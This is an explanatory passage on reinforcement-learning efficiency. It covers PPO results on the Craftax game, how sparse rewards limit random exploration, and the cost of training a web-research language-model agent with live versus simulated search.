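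Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) created the game Craftax as a fast test of exploration and long-term planning. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through a dungeon, and earns a reward for each of 67 achievements the first time the player reaches it in an attempt. On a simpler version of the game, PPO took a billion steps in under an hour on one graphics processor and averaged 90 per cent of the best possible reward.

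*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) reported a PPO agent that reached 71 per cent of the maximum reward on the full game. The agent started with no prior knowledge and trained for 20 billion steps, which would take 63 years at ten decisions a second. It learned to make armour and cast fireballs, and fought its way down to the sixth level of the dungeon. This is very inefficient by the standards of Atari 100k, but that is no great drawback when a billion further steps take a few hours of computing.

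Rewards are easier to find in Craftax than in Montezuma's Revenge. Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 attempts of up to 10,000 steps each, and it unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once. It placed a stone in about 1 per cent of attempts and entered the dungeon in 0.4 per cent. It never unlocked the other 53, but learning the early achievements makes some of the later ones reachable.

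Without such intermediate rewards, even a very fast simulator helps only a little. When the only reward is at the end of the chain, random play can reach it in 50 million steps on average if the chain has 21 choices. With 20 billion steps, 400 times as many, it can reach the end of a chain of 29 choices.

Learning more from each step can also help when steps are quick to simulate. Earlier work with fast simulators had reduced the number of updates per step to save time. Choi and colleagues found that this slowed training on their sparse-reward robot tasks, possibly because an agent needs more updates to estimate values accurately when most steps bring no reward.

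Language-model agents lie between the two extremes. They can attempt a task thousands of times in parallel, but if they use real tools during training, each attempt may involve hundreds of paid requests to an outside service. Chen, Faria and colleagues measured this cost in *DR Tulu 2* for an agent that answers research questions by searching the web. They trained it once with live searches and once with a local search engine built on downloaded pages that the agent was likely to look for.

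| | Live web | Simulated search |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of searches | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Waiting time per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

The untrained model's accuracy was 27.5 per cent, so both forms of training helped. Training with simulated searches did at least as well as training with live ones for less than a hundredth of the search cost, though this excludes the cost of the processors. Limits on the number of live searches had also kept extra processors from speeding up training.

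A search engine is unusually easy to simulate because a search doesn't change the pages it finds, so Chen and colleagues could store the pages once and reuse them for every attempt. An agent that sends emails or makes payments would need a simulator that also predicts how other people respond.
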